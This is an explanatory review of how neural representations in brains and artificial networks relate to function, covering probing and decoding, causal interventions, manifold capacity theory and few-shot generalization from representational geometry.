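# Linking neural representations to function with statistical physics, topology and causal probing

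## What it means to link a representation to a function

Brains and artificial neural networks work through the joint activity of many simple units. A neuron fires electrical spikes at some rate, and an artificial unit holds a number. Researchers can now record both in large numbers. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of 621,733 units (single neurons and small unresolved groups of them) in 139 mice. Anyone who runs an artificial network on their own machine can inspect every number inside it.

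Recordings on this scale leave open the hard question of how the arrangement of neural activity relates to what the animal or program does. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have studied this question using theories from statistical physics, topology (the mathematics of shape without regard to exact distances), and experiments that alter the activity and observe the behaviour. The three approaches use a few of the same terms.

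### Activity as a point in a space

Suppose an experimenter records three neurons while a monkey looks at a photograph of a dog, and the neurons fire at 12, 3 and 7 spikes per second. Those numbers are the population response at that moment, and they are also the coordinates of a point, (12, 3, 7), in a space with one axis per neuron. A second photograph of the dog might give a nearby point, (11, 4, 7), and a photograph of a cat might give a distant one, (2, 15, 6). Real recordings have hundreds or thousands of axes, but distances and angles follow the same formulas as in three dimensions. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, call this space the neural state space. One reason they give for working with whole populations is that a single neuron often responds to several variables at once, so its firing rate is ambiguous on its own.

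Artificial networks fit the same description. Their units come in layers, and in the simplest design each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before, applies a nonlinear function and passes on the result, called an activation. A layer's activations for one input are its population response. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer holds a separate list of activations for each token. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides such a system in two at a chosen layer. The upstream part turns the input into a list of numbers, and the downstream part turns the list into an output. Asking about function then means asking what the downstream part does, or could do, with the list.

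One of the simplest ways to use a population response is a linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the response and compares it with a threshold. In the three-neuron example, weights of 1, −1 and 0 give 9 and 7 for the two dog photographs and −13 for the cat, so a threshold of zero separates the dogs from the cat. Geometrically, the readout divides the space of responses with a flat plane and registers which side each response falls on. Two classes are linearly separable if a flat plane can divide them. If only a curved surface can, a single linear readout will fail to separate them.

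A probe is a readout that the researcher adds from outside the network. The researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each input with the property of interest (such as noun or verb), trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, and measures its accuracy on held-out inputs. A linear probe can compute only linear readouts, while more flexible probes have hidden layers. Neuroscientists use the same method on recorded neurons and call it decoding.

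### Four dimensions of representation

The word "representation" is confusing because people use it for claims of very different strength. Harding notes that machine-learning researchers often apply it to any intermediate activation, while philosophers of cognitive science expect a representation to help explain what the system does. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence for such claims along four dimensions: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality.

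Their running example is a person who looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it. Call the ripeness of the apple *s*, the neural response *r*, and any other feature, such as the colour of the packaging, *n*. Two quantities from information theory do most of the work. Entropy, H, measures how uncertain a variable is, and mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given". Then:

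- Sensitivity is I(*s*;*r*)/H(*s*), the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes. At 1, an observer could infer ripeness from the response without error.
- Specificity is I(*s*;*r*)/H(*r*), the share of the response's own variability that ripeness accounts for.
- Invariance is 1 − I(*n*;*r*|*s*)/H(*r*|*s*). It is high when, among apples of equal ripeness, the other feature explains little of the variation left in the response.

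Sensitivity, specificity and invariance can differ for the same response, as a made-up example shows. Suppose half the apples are ripe, so that H(*s*) is one bit, and the response takes four equally common patterns, two for ripe apples and two for unripe ones. The pattern always reveals whether an apple is ripe, so sensitivity is 1. The response has two bits of variability, but ripeness explains only one of them, so specificity is 0.5. Invariance to packaging is 0 if the packaging determines which of the two patterns appears, and 1 if random noise does.

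All of these values depend on which features the experimenter included. If the apples turn red as they ripen, a response to colour alone will look sensitive to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues recommend varying colour and ripeness independently, by including apples that can be ripe while still green.

Functionality differs from the other three criteria because measures of statistical association can't establish it by themselves. A response is functional if later processing uses the information it carries, which is a causal claim. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with a "spill-over" area. In the ripeness example, this would be a patch of brain that receives a copy of the ripeness signal but sends nothing onward to any process concerned with ripeness. If the copy is exact, the patch scores the same as the original on sensitivity, specificity and invariance, because the three formulas contain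 only *s*, *n* and *r*. Its activity also predicts whether the person will eat the apple, since the original signal drives both the patch and the decision. But removing the patch would not change which apples the person chooses.

A representation, in the weaker sense of the word, is a pattern of activity that carries information about some property of the input, the world or the task, whether or not anything uses that information. This definition is the practical one because most studies establish only that a pattern carries information.

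### Potential use and actual use

"Function" similarly has two senses that need to be separated. A representation's potential use is the task a later stage could perform with it, while its actual use is the behaviour it drives.

Decoding is evidence of potential use at most, and only under one of the two interpretations that Pohl and colleagues distinguish. Under the first, a decoder is a statistical tool for detecting whether information is present, so the most powerful decoder available is the right choice, with precautions against overfitting. Under the second, which is the one relevant to potential use, a decoder is a model of how the next stage of the brain reads the activity. Analysts who take this view usually use only linear decoders, on the assumption that a single downstream neuron or layer could do the same job. Meshulam and colleagues interpret their own decoding analysis as measuring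 potential use, or what downstream neurons "would be able to determine from the activity". They found activity that correlated with the mouse's coming movement almost everywhere in the brain. They also cite earlier studies in which experimenters silenced regions thought to be important for a decision and saw little change in behaviour.

Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, tested both kinds of use in one task. Mice saw striped patterns on a left and a right screen and turned a wheel to bring the higher-contrast one to the centre, or held the wheel still if no pattern appeared. The researchers imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex and could decode from most of the imaged area whether a mouse was about to move. The signal was strongest in primary motor and somatosensory cortex, where electrode recordings showed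 that 15.3% and 20.1% of neurons predicted movement. The researchers then silenced 52 sites with a laser, one at a time. Choices shifted only when they silenced visual cortex (by 35%) or a frontal area (by 22%), and the size of the shift closely followed how well activity at that site encoded the visual pattern. Silencing motor and somatosensory cortex had only minor effects on whether the mice moved.

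So the decodability of the pattern was a good guide to a site's causal role, while the decodability of the movement was a poor one, and the decoding results alone could not have revealed this difference. The negative result for movement deserves some caution, because several regions may carry the same signal and compensate for one another when a laser silences just one. Zatka-Haas and colleagues list this among the reasons an inactivation can have no effect.

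A response that predicts the animal's choice as well as the stimulus isn't much safer evidence of use than one that predicts the stimulus alone. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017) point out in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* that choice-related activity may come from signals that later stages send back.

### What a successful probe does and does not establish

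In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why high probe accuracy does not show that a network uses a property. The probe may have detected a correlated property, such as how common a word is instead of its part of speech. A flexible enough probe may learn the task on its own, even where the activations lack the information. Later layers may also never use the property.

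Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the representation. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and the standard task of assigning each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might have label 17 wherever it appeared. No fact about English predicts these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

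| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on meaningless labels. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer does nearly as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion about which layer is better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was clearly higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

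*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that the control task gives each word one fixed label, whereas a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The ideal strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which is not true of real language. This objection affects how to interpret the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task, but not the basic finding that a flexible probe can learn arbitrary labels. The general concern also applies to models newer than ELMo. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined published measurements of whether language models register that they are being tested, and found that a direction carrying no information about testing still recovered a substantial fraction of each published score.

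Even a perfect score on every control would not show that a model uses the information a probe recovers. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrate this in a small image model that counts black shapes on a grid. The model holds one list of activations for each patch of the image, plus one summary list from which it produces the count. In the final layers, probes on patches that contain a shape recover the total count with over 90% accuracy. Yet when the researchers copied those activations from an image with two shapes into the model's run on an image with one, the answer stayed at one. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same patches, but copying the activations changed the answer from one to two. Probing alone would therefore have led a researcher to the wrong layers. These results held across 20 pairs of images, but they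 come from one model on a toy task.

Results from large language models are similar but less stark. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a linear probe for the truth of factual statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B and broke the model's activations down into a dictionary of 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's True-or-False answer depended on them. The tops of the two rankings shared only 11 to 14% of their features. Removing shared features flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The gap narrowed when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, with shared features flipping 12.2% of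 answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The probe therefore had some relevance to the model's answers, but its weights were a poor guide to which features those answers depended on. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that the mismatch varies between models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, probes often recovered category relations with reasonable accuracy along directions that only weakly controlled the model's choice of words.

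### Two senses of "manifold"

Much of the work on population responses uses the term "manifold", which has a strict meaning and a looser one that are easy to confuse. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, as the surface of the Earth does. Neural data rarely meet this definition because noise and sparse sampling produce a cloud of points rather than a smooth surface.

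An object manifold is the set of population responses to all the variants of one object or class. The responses to images of dogs of every breed, from every angle and at every size, form the dog manifold, and the responses to cats form another. Researchers want to know whether a readout can separate these manifolds. Manifold capacity measures this as, roughly, the number of object manifolds per neuron that a linear readout can separate.

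An activity manifold is the low-dimensional surface that contains all of a neural population's activity, whatever the animal is doing. Chung and Abbott cite the cells that track which way a mammal's head is pointing, whose joint activity lies on a ring. Researchers study the shape of this single surface, which persistent homology can describe by counting its loops and cavities. The two senses of "manifold" differ in which responses the researcher groups together. Shape doesn't distinguish them, since the responses to one object turned through a full circle may also form a ring.

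### Three kinds of evidence

Work that connects structure to function offers evidence of three kinds, and they answer different questions.

Derivation works out what must follow from a set of assumptions. For example, if the next stage is a linear readout and the object manifolds have a certain size and dimension, we can calculate how many manifolds the readout can separate. The result shows what a given structure would make possible in any system that meets the assumptions, but it cannot show that a particular brain or network contains such a readout.

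Measurement shows what structure a particular system has. It includes probing, estimating the size of object manifolds, and searching for rings in recorded activity. A measurement can show that the conditions of a theory hold, or that a simple readout could extract certain information. It can't show that the system uses that information, because an area that only receives it as spill-over from elsewhere would pass the same tests.

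Intervention tests whether behaviour depends on the structure. The experimenter changes the activity, leaves the input alone and watches the output. This is the only one of the three that tests use directly, but its results can be hard to interpret. An intervention may alter more than the experimenter intended, or remove only part of its target. Barez and colleagues also warn that unchanged behaviour does not prove that the system didn't use the information, because it may have switched to a second copy elsewhere.

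## Manifold capacity: what a linear readout can separate

Suppose a population of neurons has one manifold for each of a hundred objects, and a downstream neuron should fire for some of the objects and stay silent for the rest. Whether any set of weights achieves this depends on the number of objects, the number of neurons and the shapes of the manifolds. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) worked out this dependence in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, building on Thomas Cover's and Elizabeth Gardner's earlier results for single points.

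### Cover's count for points

Take P points in a space with N axes, one per neuron, and give each point a label of +1 or −1. There are 2^P ways to do this. A readout with weights w achieves a given labelling if the weighted sum w·x is positive for every point x labelled +1 and negative for every point labelled −1. (The threshold here is zero, so the dividing plane passes through the origin. An extra axis with a constant value restores an adjustable threshold.)

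In 1965 Cover counted the labellings that some readout can achieve. He assumed only that the points are in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The count is

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)].

This count can be derived by adding points one at a time. If one of the planes that achieve a given labelling of the first P points passes through the new point, tilting it slightly either way gives the new point either label, so one labelling becomes two. If none does, the new point can take only one label. Planes through the new point have one less degree of freedom, so C(P, N−1) of the old labellings split, and C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1). The sum above satisfies this rule.

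With two neurons, a readout can achieve 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four points. The achievable share is exactly half whenever the number of points P is twice the number of neurons N. This is because the share, C(P, N)/2^P, equals the probability that P−1 tosses of a fair coin give at most N−1 heads, which is one half by symmetry when P = 2N. With 100 neurons, a readout can achieve more than 99.99% of the labellings of 150 points but fewer than 0.1% of the labellings of 250. The transition sharpens as N grows, because the spread in the number of heads grows only as the square root of the number of tosses. In the limit of large N, it becomes a step at two points per neuron, which is the capacity for single points.

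### Gardner's volume of solutions

Chung and colleagues knew of no full extension of Cover's count to manifolds, which contain infinitely many points, so they used a method that the physicist Gardner introduced in 1988. Gardner measured the size of the set of weight vectors that solve a task, rather than counting labellings as Cover had.

Doubling every weight leaves each point on the same side of the plane, so the length of w is arbitrary and is fixed by convention at √N. The possible readouts then form a sphere. Each labelled point rules out the half of the sphere that would put it on the wrong side, and the part that remains after all P points is the volume of solutions, Z. As points accumulate, this volume goes from exponentially large in N below the capacity to zero above it (Chung, 2017, *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*).

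Gardner's method also handles a stricter demand, that every point should lie at some distance from the dividing plane. This distance is the margin, and it protects the readout against noise. In symbols, the readout must satisfy y(w·x) ≥ κ for each point x with label y. Writing α for the largest achievable ratio P/N, and t for a random number from the standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, Gardner's result for points is

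1/α₀(κ) = average of (κ − t)² over t, counting only cases where t < κ.

At κ = 0 the average is 1/2, so α₀ = 2, in agreement with Cover. At κ = 1 the capacity falls to about 0.52. For 100 neurons and points at distance 1 from the origin, κ = 1 means a gap of only 0.1 between the plane and the nearest point, so even a modest margin greatly reduces capacity.

This result requires the typical size of Z when the points and labels are random. The average of Z can be unrepresentative because a few arrangements with enormous volumes can dominate it. The average of log Z avoids this problem but is hard to calculate directly. The replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, rewrites it as the limit of (average of Zⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to zero. For a whole number n, Zⁿ is the joint volume for n copies, or replicas, of the readout that all solve the same task. Averaging over the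 random points leaves an expression that depends only on how similar the copies are to one another. One then assumes that every pair of copies is equally similar and continues the formula from whole numbers down to zero. As P/N approaches the capacity, the region of solutions shrinks and the copies become identical. The capacity α is the value of P/N at which this region vanishes.

The continuation to zero is not rigorous in general. Cover's exact count provides an independent check on it for points, and Chung and colleagues checked their formulas for manifolds against simulations.

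### Bounds for manifolds

The readout must give every point on an object manifold the same label. Chung and colleagues model each manifold as a bounded set that varies along D directions around a centre, and they first consider very small and very large manifolds.

If the manifolds shrink to their centres, the problem is Cover's, and 1/α = 1/2. If they grow without limit, each one fills an entire D-dimensional flat space. A readout can give one label to such a space only if its weights are perpendicular to all D directions, since otherwise some part of the space would cross the plane. With P manifolds in general position, that uses up PD of the N available directions. The remaining N − PD must separate P centres, which is possible up to P = 2(N − PD), or 1/α = 1/2 + D. Real manifolds fall in between:

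1/2 ≤ 1/α ≤ 1/2 + D.

For 100 neurons and D = 10, the readout can separate between about 9.5 and 200 manifolds, depending on their size. A direct count explains the lower figure. Nine unlimited flat spaces use up 90 directions, and the remaining ten are plenty for separating the nine centres, but ten such spaces use up all 100.

The bounds show that the number of separable manifolds grows in proportion to the number of neurons, even though each manifold contains infinitely many points. But the bounds differ by a factor of 21 in this example, and the gap widens as D grows. Narrowing the gap requires information about the manifolds' size and shape.

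### The mean-field formula

Chung and colleagues add three assumptions. The directions and centres of the manifolds are random and independent, the labels are random with equal odds, and N and P both go to infinity while P/N and D stay fixed (the mean-field limit). The other manifolds then influence any single manifold only through their combined effect on the readout's weights. This effect is Gaussian because it is the sum of very many small independent contributions. This reduces a problem about P manifolds in N dimensions to one about a single manifold in D + 1 dimensions, D for its internal variation and one for its centre.

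Let S stand for the coordinates of a point on the manifold in those D + 1 dimensions. Let T be a vector of D + 1 independent Gaussian numbers, representing the weights that the other manifolds would impose along this manifold's directions. Let V be the weights the readout ends up with along the same directions, after accounting for the label. Then

The manifold capacity α at margin κ is given by 1/α(κ) = ⟨F(T)⟩, where the brackets denote an average over the vector T. F(T) is the smallest value of ‖V − T‖² among vectors V that satisfy V·S ≥ κ for every point S on the manifold.

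If T, the weights that suit all the other manifolds, already classifies this one correctly, V can equal T and F is zero. Otherwise, F is the squared distance from T to the nearest V that classifies this manifold correctly.

The formula reproduces both bounds at zero margin. For a single point, T is one number. Half the time it has the right sign and contributes nothing, and half the time V must move to zero, which contributes T², so the average is 1/2. For an unlimited flat space, V must also be zero along all D internal directions. Each direction adds 1 on average, which gives 1/2 + D. So 1/α can also be read as the average number of dimensions that each manifold uses up, and the readout reaches capacity when the manifolds have used up all N.

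### Anchor points, radius and dimension

The nearest V has the form T + λS̃, where λ ≥ 0 and S̃ is a particular point on the manifold or in its convex hull (the manifold with its hollows filled in). Chung and colleagues call S̃ the anchor point. Replacing every manifold with its anchor point would leave the widest-margin readout unchanged, because the readout's weights are a weighted sum of the anchor points, each multiplied by its label.

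For a given T, a manifold may lie entirely clear of the dividing plane (or, with a margin, the plane at the margin's edge), in which case λ = 0. It may touch the plane at one point, which is then the anchor. A manifold with flat sides, such as a square, may touch the plane along an edge, and the anchor then lies somewhere on that edge. The whole manifold may also lie in the plane, with the anchor in its interior. The anchor on the dog manifold therefore moves as the other manifolds change position, and the random vector T represents that movement.

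Two averages over T summarise where the anchors fall. Write s̃ for the anchor's position relative to the manifold's centre, ŝ for its direction alone, and t for the D internal components of T. With all lengths in units of the centre's distance from the origin,

- the anchor radius R_M satisfies R_M² = average of ‖s̃‖²;
- the anchor dimension is D_M = average of (t·ŝ)².

If the anchors vary along a single line, D_M is 1. For a small ball, the anchors can lie in any direction and D_M equals D. For other shapes, D_M can be much lower than D. Chung and colleagues give the example of a D-dimensional octahedron, which has two corners on each axis. When this shape is small, its anchors are nearly always corners and D_M is about 2 log D, or roughly 9 for D = 100. They also computed D_M for a small ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long, and got about 14.

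These numbers depend on size as well as shape. As the ellipsoid grows, even its short axes become long enough to cross the dividing plane, the readout has to be perpendicular to more of them, and D_M rises towards 200. Expanding the whole manifold changes capacity, and the anchor measures along with it, but doesn't change standard measures of dimension based on the variance along each axis.

### Capacity from two numbers

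When D_M is large, R_M and D_M are enough to estimate the capacity. Chung and colleagues found that in practice a D_M of about 5 suffices. Their approximation treats each manifold as a single point with an extra margin:

α ≈ α₀(R_M√D_M / √(1 + R_M²)) at κ = 0.

The quantity R_M√D_M is roughly how far the manifold extends from its centre towards the plane. Capacity starts to fall steeply when this distance is about 1, that is, when R_M is about 1/√D_M. For a manifold with 100 effective dimensions, this happens when the radius is about one tenth of the centre's distance from the origin.

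If R_M√D_M is large, Gardner's function simplifies to α₀(κ) ≈ 1/κ², and the approximation becomes

α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D.

This short form is quoted most often. With D_M = 10 and 100 neurons, the two expressions give the following numbers of separable manifolds.

| Anchor radius R_M | Point-with-margin formula | Short formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 124 | 1,010 |

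The last entry is impossible because at most 200 manifolds can be separable. With the original anchor measures, the short formula is reliable only for manifolds that are large relative to their distance from the origin.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, use the same short formula but define R and D so that it follows almost directly from the definitions. They start from two squared lengths. The first, a, comes from projecting a random Gaussian vector onto the set of all sums of the anchor points with non-negative coefficients. The second, b, comes from the same projection after subtracting each manifold's centre from its anchors. a always equals b/(1 + (b − a)/a). Averaging a and dividing by the number of manifolds gives 1/α, doing the same with b gives D, and the typical size of (b − a)/a gives 1/R². The only approximation is replacing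 averages of ratios with ratios of averages, which they report works well empirically. They also checked that R and D follow the true radius and dimension of artificial Gaussian clouds, for radii from 0.8 to 2 and dimensions from 2 to 10. R values from papers that define R differently are not interchangeable, particularly for small manifolds.

### The version for recorded data

An experimenter has a fixed number of neurons and perhaps eight object categories, so they cannot keep adding manifolds until the readout fails. Instead, they usually keep the same manifolds and reduce the number of dimensions.

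Suppose we record the responses of N neurons to P categories. We project all the responses onto a random subspace of n dimensions, where n is smaller than N, assign random labels to the categories, and test whether a plane through the origin separates them. Repeating this many times gives the probability of success, p_n. The critical dimension is the smallest n at which p_n reaches 0.5, and the capacity is P divided by the critical dimension. If eight categories have a critical dimension of 40, the capacity is 0.2. For single points, this agrees with Cover's result that P points are separable half the time in P/2 dimensions. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses the critical dimension to measure how robust the separation is, because a smaller critical dimension means the categories stay separable when projected onto fewer random dimensions.

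*Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* distinguishes manifold capacity from the accuracy of the best possible decoder. A decoder with access to every neuron may separate two sets of categories equally well, but separating the set with the higher capacity takes fewer neurons.

Estimating p_n by brute force is slow, and Chou, Le and colleagues give a formula that avoids it:

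1/α = (1/P) × average over y and t of ‖projection of t onto cone(y)‖².

Here y is a random labelling, t is a random Gaussian vector with N components, and cone(y) is the set of all non-negative linear combinations of the recorded responses, each multiplied by its label.

This works because the average squared length of a random Gaussian vector's projection measures dimension. For a flat d-dimensional subspace the average is d, and the same average defines the dimension of a cone. A readout solves the task if its weights make no obtuse angle with any vector in the cone, and a random n-dimensional subspace is likely to contain such weights once n exceeds the cone's dimension. So the cone's dimension is approximately the critical dimension, and dividing it by P gives 1/α. For P perpendicular points, the cone consists of all vectors with non-negative coordinates along P axes. Each axis contributes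 1/2 to the average, so α is again 2. In the original theory, F(T) is the squared length of the projection onto the cone of a single manifold.

In practice, a computer draws a few hundred pairs of y and t, solves a standard optimisation problem for each pair, and averages the results. The solutions also give the anchor points, which are used to calculate the radius and dimension. Chou, Le and colleagues state that the random-subspace capacity differs from the formula's value by an amount of order 1/N.

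### Few neurons and few manifolds

The assumption that N and P are infinite is the least troublesome. With 100 neurons, Cover's count shows that linear separation already goes from nearly certain to nearly impossible as the number of points rises from 150 to 250. The assumption that D stays fixed as N grows is more serious, because real manifolds usually vary at least slightly along every available axis. Chung and colleagues tested this with ellipsoids whose axis lengths came from one class of images in GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. The ellipsoids had D = 1,023 in a 1,024-dimensional space. The mean-field capacity still agreed with simulations, because most of the axes were very short and the effective dimension of the small ellipsoids was only about 15.

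With very few manifolds, such as two categories, there is no sharp transition. The random-subspace definition still gives a number, but it is closer to a measure of how many dimensions the task needs than of how many objects would fit.

### Random labels

Capacity under random labels averages over every way of splitting the objects into two groups, including splits that no animal would need. A neural population that represents animals in one region of activity space and vehicles in another could make those two categories easy to separate while having a low capacity for arbitrary splits.

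Chung and colleagues relaxed part of the assumption by allowing unequal numbers of positive and negative labels, as when a readout should respond to one object and ignore the rest. If a fraction f of the labels is positive, the capacity for points grows roughly as 1/(f |log f|) as f shrinks. Capacity for manifolds increases in this way only when f multiplied by the squared radius is well below 1, with the radius measured relative to the distance from the origin to the manifold's centre. If one label in a hundred is positive, the increase fades as the radius approaches ten times that distance. For larger manifolds, the capacity falls towards 1/D however rare positive labels are.

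In *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) let the experimenter choose the labels. For two conditions, their formula is the cone projection above with the labels fixed at +1 and −1, so the average is over t alone. They argue that the assumptions of random labels and simple Gaussian correlations often fail in biological data. On neural recordings, their formula matched the capacity they found by simulation much better than the earlier theories did. A capacity for chosen labels is somewhat less general, because it describes how well the population supports one task or set of tasks.

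### Random orientations

In real data, the dog manifold probably lies closer to the cat manifold than to the car manifold, and turning different objects to the left may shift the responses to them in similar directions. Both patterns violate the assumption that centres and axes are independent, and they have opposite effects on capacity.

Sharing axes can greatly increase capacity, as the flat-space example shows. With 100 neurons and D = 10, a readout can separate about nine manifolds of unlimited extent if each varies along its own ten directions. If they all vary along the same ten, the readout only has to be orthogonal to those ten directions, which leaves 90 for separating the centres, enough for about 180 manifolds.

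Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, rebuilt the replica calculation with a table of correlations between all the centres and axes. The formula keeps its form, as an average of a smallest squared distance between V and T, but the correlations and labels now stretch the distance in some directions and compress it in others. They solved the case of spheres of radius r with centres at distance r₀, where all pairs of axes have correlation λ and all pairs of centres have correlation ψ. For a given dimension and zero margin, the capacity depends only on the ratio

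r√(1 − λ) / (r₀√(1 − ψ)).

An axis correlation of 0.75 therefore helps the readout as much as halving the radius would, and a centre correlation of 0.75 hurts it as much as moving the manifolds halfway to the origin. Spheres with fully correlated axes are as easy to separate as points, while fully correlated centres reduce the capacity to zero.

Wakhloo and colleagues tested this correction on responses from ResNet50, an image network trained without labels on the ImageNet photographs. They compared several capacity estimates with a direct simulation. An earlier method, which removed the strongest correlations between centres before applying the original theory, considerably overestimated the capacity in the later layers, while their formula followed the simulation. Their theory still describes the correlations with a Gaussian distribution and assumes random labels. Chou, Kim and colleagues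 drop both assumptions by computing capacity directly from the recorded responses.

### Linear readout

The assumption of a linear readout is the hardest to defend for the brain, where a neuron's dendrites may perform nonlinear operations on its inputs before the cell body sums them. This assumption also limits what capacity can detect. In the early layers of deep networks, manifolds are so entangled that linear capacity stays close to its lower bound and doesn't reveal any improvement from one layer to the next.

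In *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information*, Mignacco, Chou and Chung (2024) replace the single readout with several. They use K fixed planes to divide the space of responses into up to 2^K regions, each with its own weights. The regions represent contexts, such as seeing an object and hearing it. The classifier uses only the weights for the region that contains the current response, so each decision is linear but the overall boundary can bend.

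For single random points, the capacity reaches 2^(K+1) per neuron if the K planes are perpendicular to one another, and it is lower if they are correlated. With no planes this is Cover's value of 2, and with three it is 16. Three planes also mean eight times as many weights, so the ratio remains two points per adjustable weight. The extra contexts are useful for measurement because, with enough of them, capacity begins to rise across the early layers, where the linear version is flat. Capacity also depends on the choice of planes. In a test with four Gaussian clouds, a plane oriented along the difference between two of the cloud centres gave a higher capacity than a random one.

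More flexible readouts have the same problem that Hewitt and Liang found with flexible probes, because a high capacity may reflect the power of the readout as much as the quality of the representation. Mignacco and colleagues report capacity as a function of K, which at least makes that trade-off visible. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends the theory from two-way labels to continuous outputs such as an angle. It also links the two definitions of capacity by rewriting the mean-field manifolds as random projections of fixed ones.

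All the two-way versions require the readout to classify every point on every manifold correctly. Neural noise can make this impossible, since a single response to a dog that lands among the responses to cats is enough to prevent separation. The random-subspace definition gives no value unless the manifolds are separable with all N neurons. Chung and colleagues suggest allowing the readout a small number of errors, which requires a different calculation. Few-shot learning, where the readout must classify new examples after training on only a handful, also requires a different calculation.

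## Predicting generalization from geometry, and why function does not fix representation

People can often recognise a new kind of animal after seeing one or two photographs of it. Manifold capacity concerns whether a plane can separate manifolds whose points are all available in advance, so it doesn't describe this ability. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out how often a readout will make mistakes on new examples after learning from only a few.

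### Learning from a few examples

Suppose the readout has to distinguish coatis from numbats using m photographs of each. It averages the population responses to the coati photographs into one point, the coati prototype, and does the same for the numbats. It then assigns each new response to the nearer prototype. This readout is linear. Its weights are the difference between the two prototypes, and its separating plane lies halfway between them.

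Call the two classes a and b. A new example of a goes wrong when it lands closer to b's prototype. The difference between its squared distances to the two prototypes has an average, which favours the right answer if the classes are well separated, and a random spread around that average. Half the average difference divided by the spread of half the difference is the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. When the responses vary along many axes, the spread is roughly Gaussian, so the error rate is the chance that a standard Gaussian number exceeds the SNR. An SNR of 0 means 50% errors, 1 means 16% and 2 means 2.3%. Keeping only the largest terms,

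SNR_a = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D_a m) + L_b/m + L_a].

- R_a² is the average squared distance of a's responses from their centre, and R_b² is the same for b.
- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the two centres divided by R_a².
- R_b²/R_a² − 1 is a bias. A prototype made from few examples misses the true centre, and it misses by more if the class is spread out. New examples of the more spread-out class therefore end up too often on the wrong side.
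- D_a is the dimension of a's manifold: the square of the summed variances along its axes, divided by the sum of their squares. It is 36 for 36 equal axes and close to 1 if one axis dominates.
- L_a, the overlap of signal and noise, is S times the share of a's variance that lies along the line between the centres. L_b is the same for b.

These radii and dimensions come from ordinary variances, so they differ from the anchor-point measures R_M and D_M.

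When S = 0.5, D_a = 36, the classes are equal in size and neither varies along the line between their centres, one example of each gives an SNR of ½ × 0.5 × √36 = 1.5, or an error rate of 6.7%. The table adds an overlap, where 2% of each class's variance lies along the line (so L_a = L_b = 0.01), and then a bias, where R_b² is 80% of R_a².

| Examples of each class | No overlap | With overlap | With overlap and bias |
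|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 12.6% | 24.6% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

More examples remove the bias and most of the noise, but L_a is not divided by m, so some errors remain however many examples the readout is trained on. A readout that also used the shape of the manifolds could avoid these errors where the classes are linearly separable. Sorscher and colleagues found that a margin-maximising readout of this kind did about as well as prototypes with up to roughly eight examples, and better with more.

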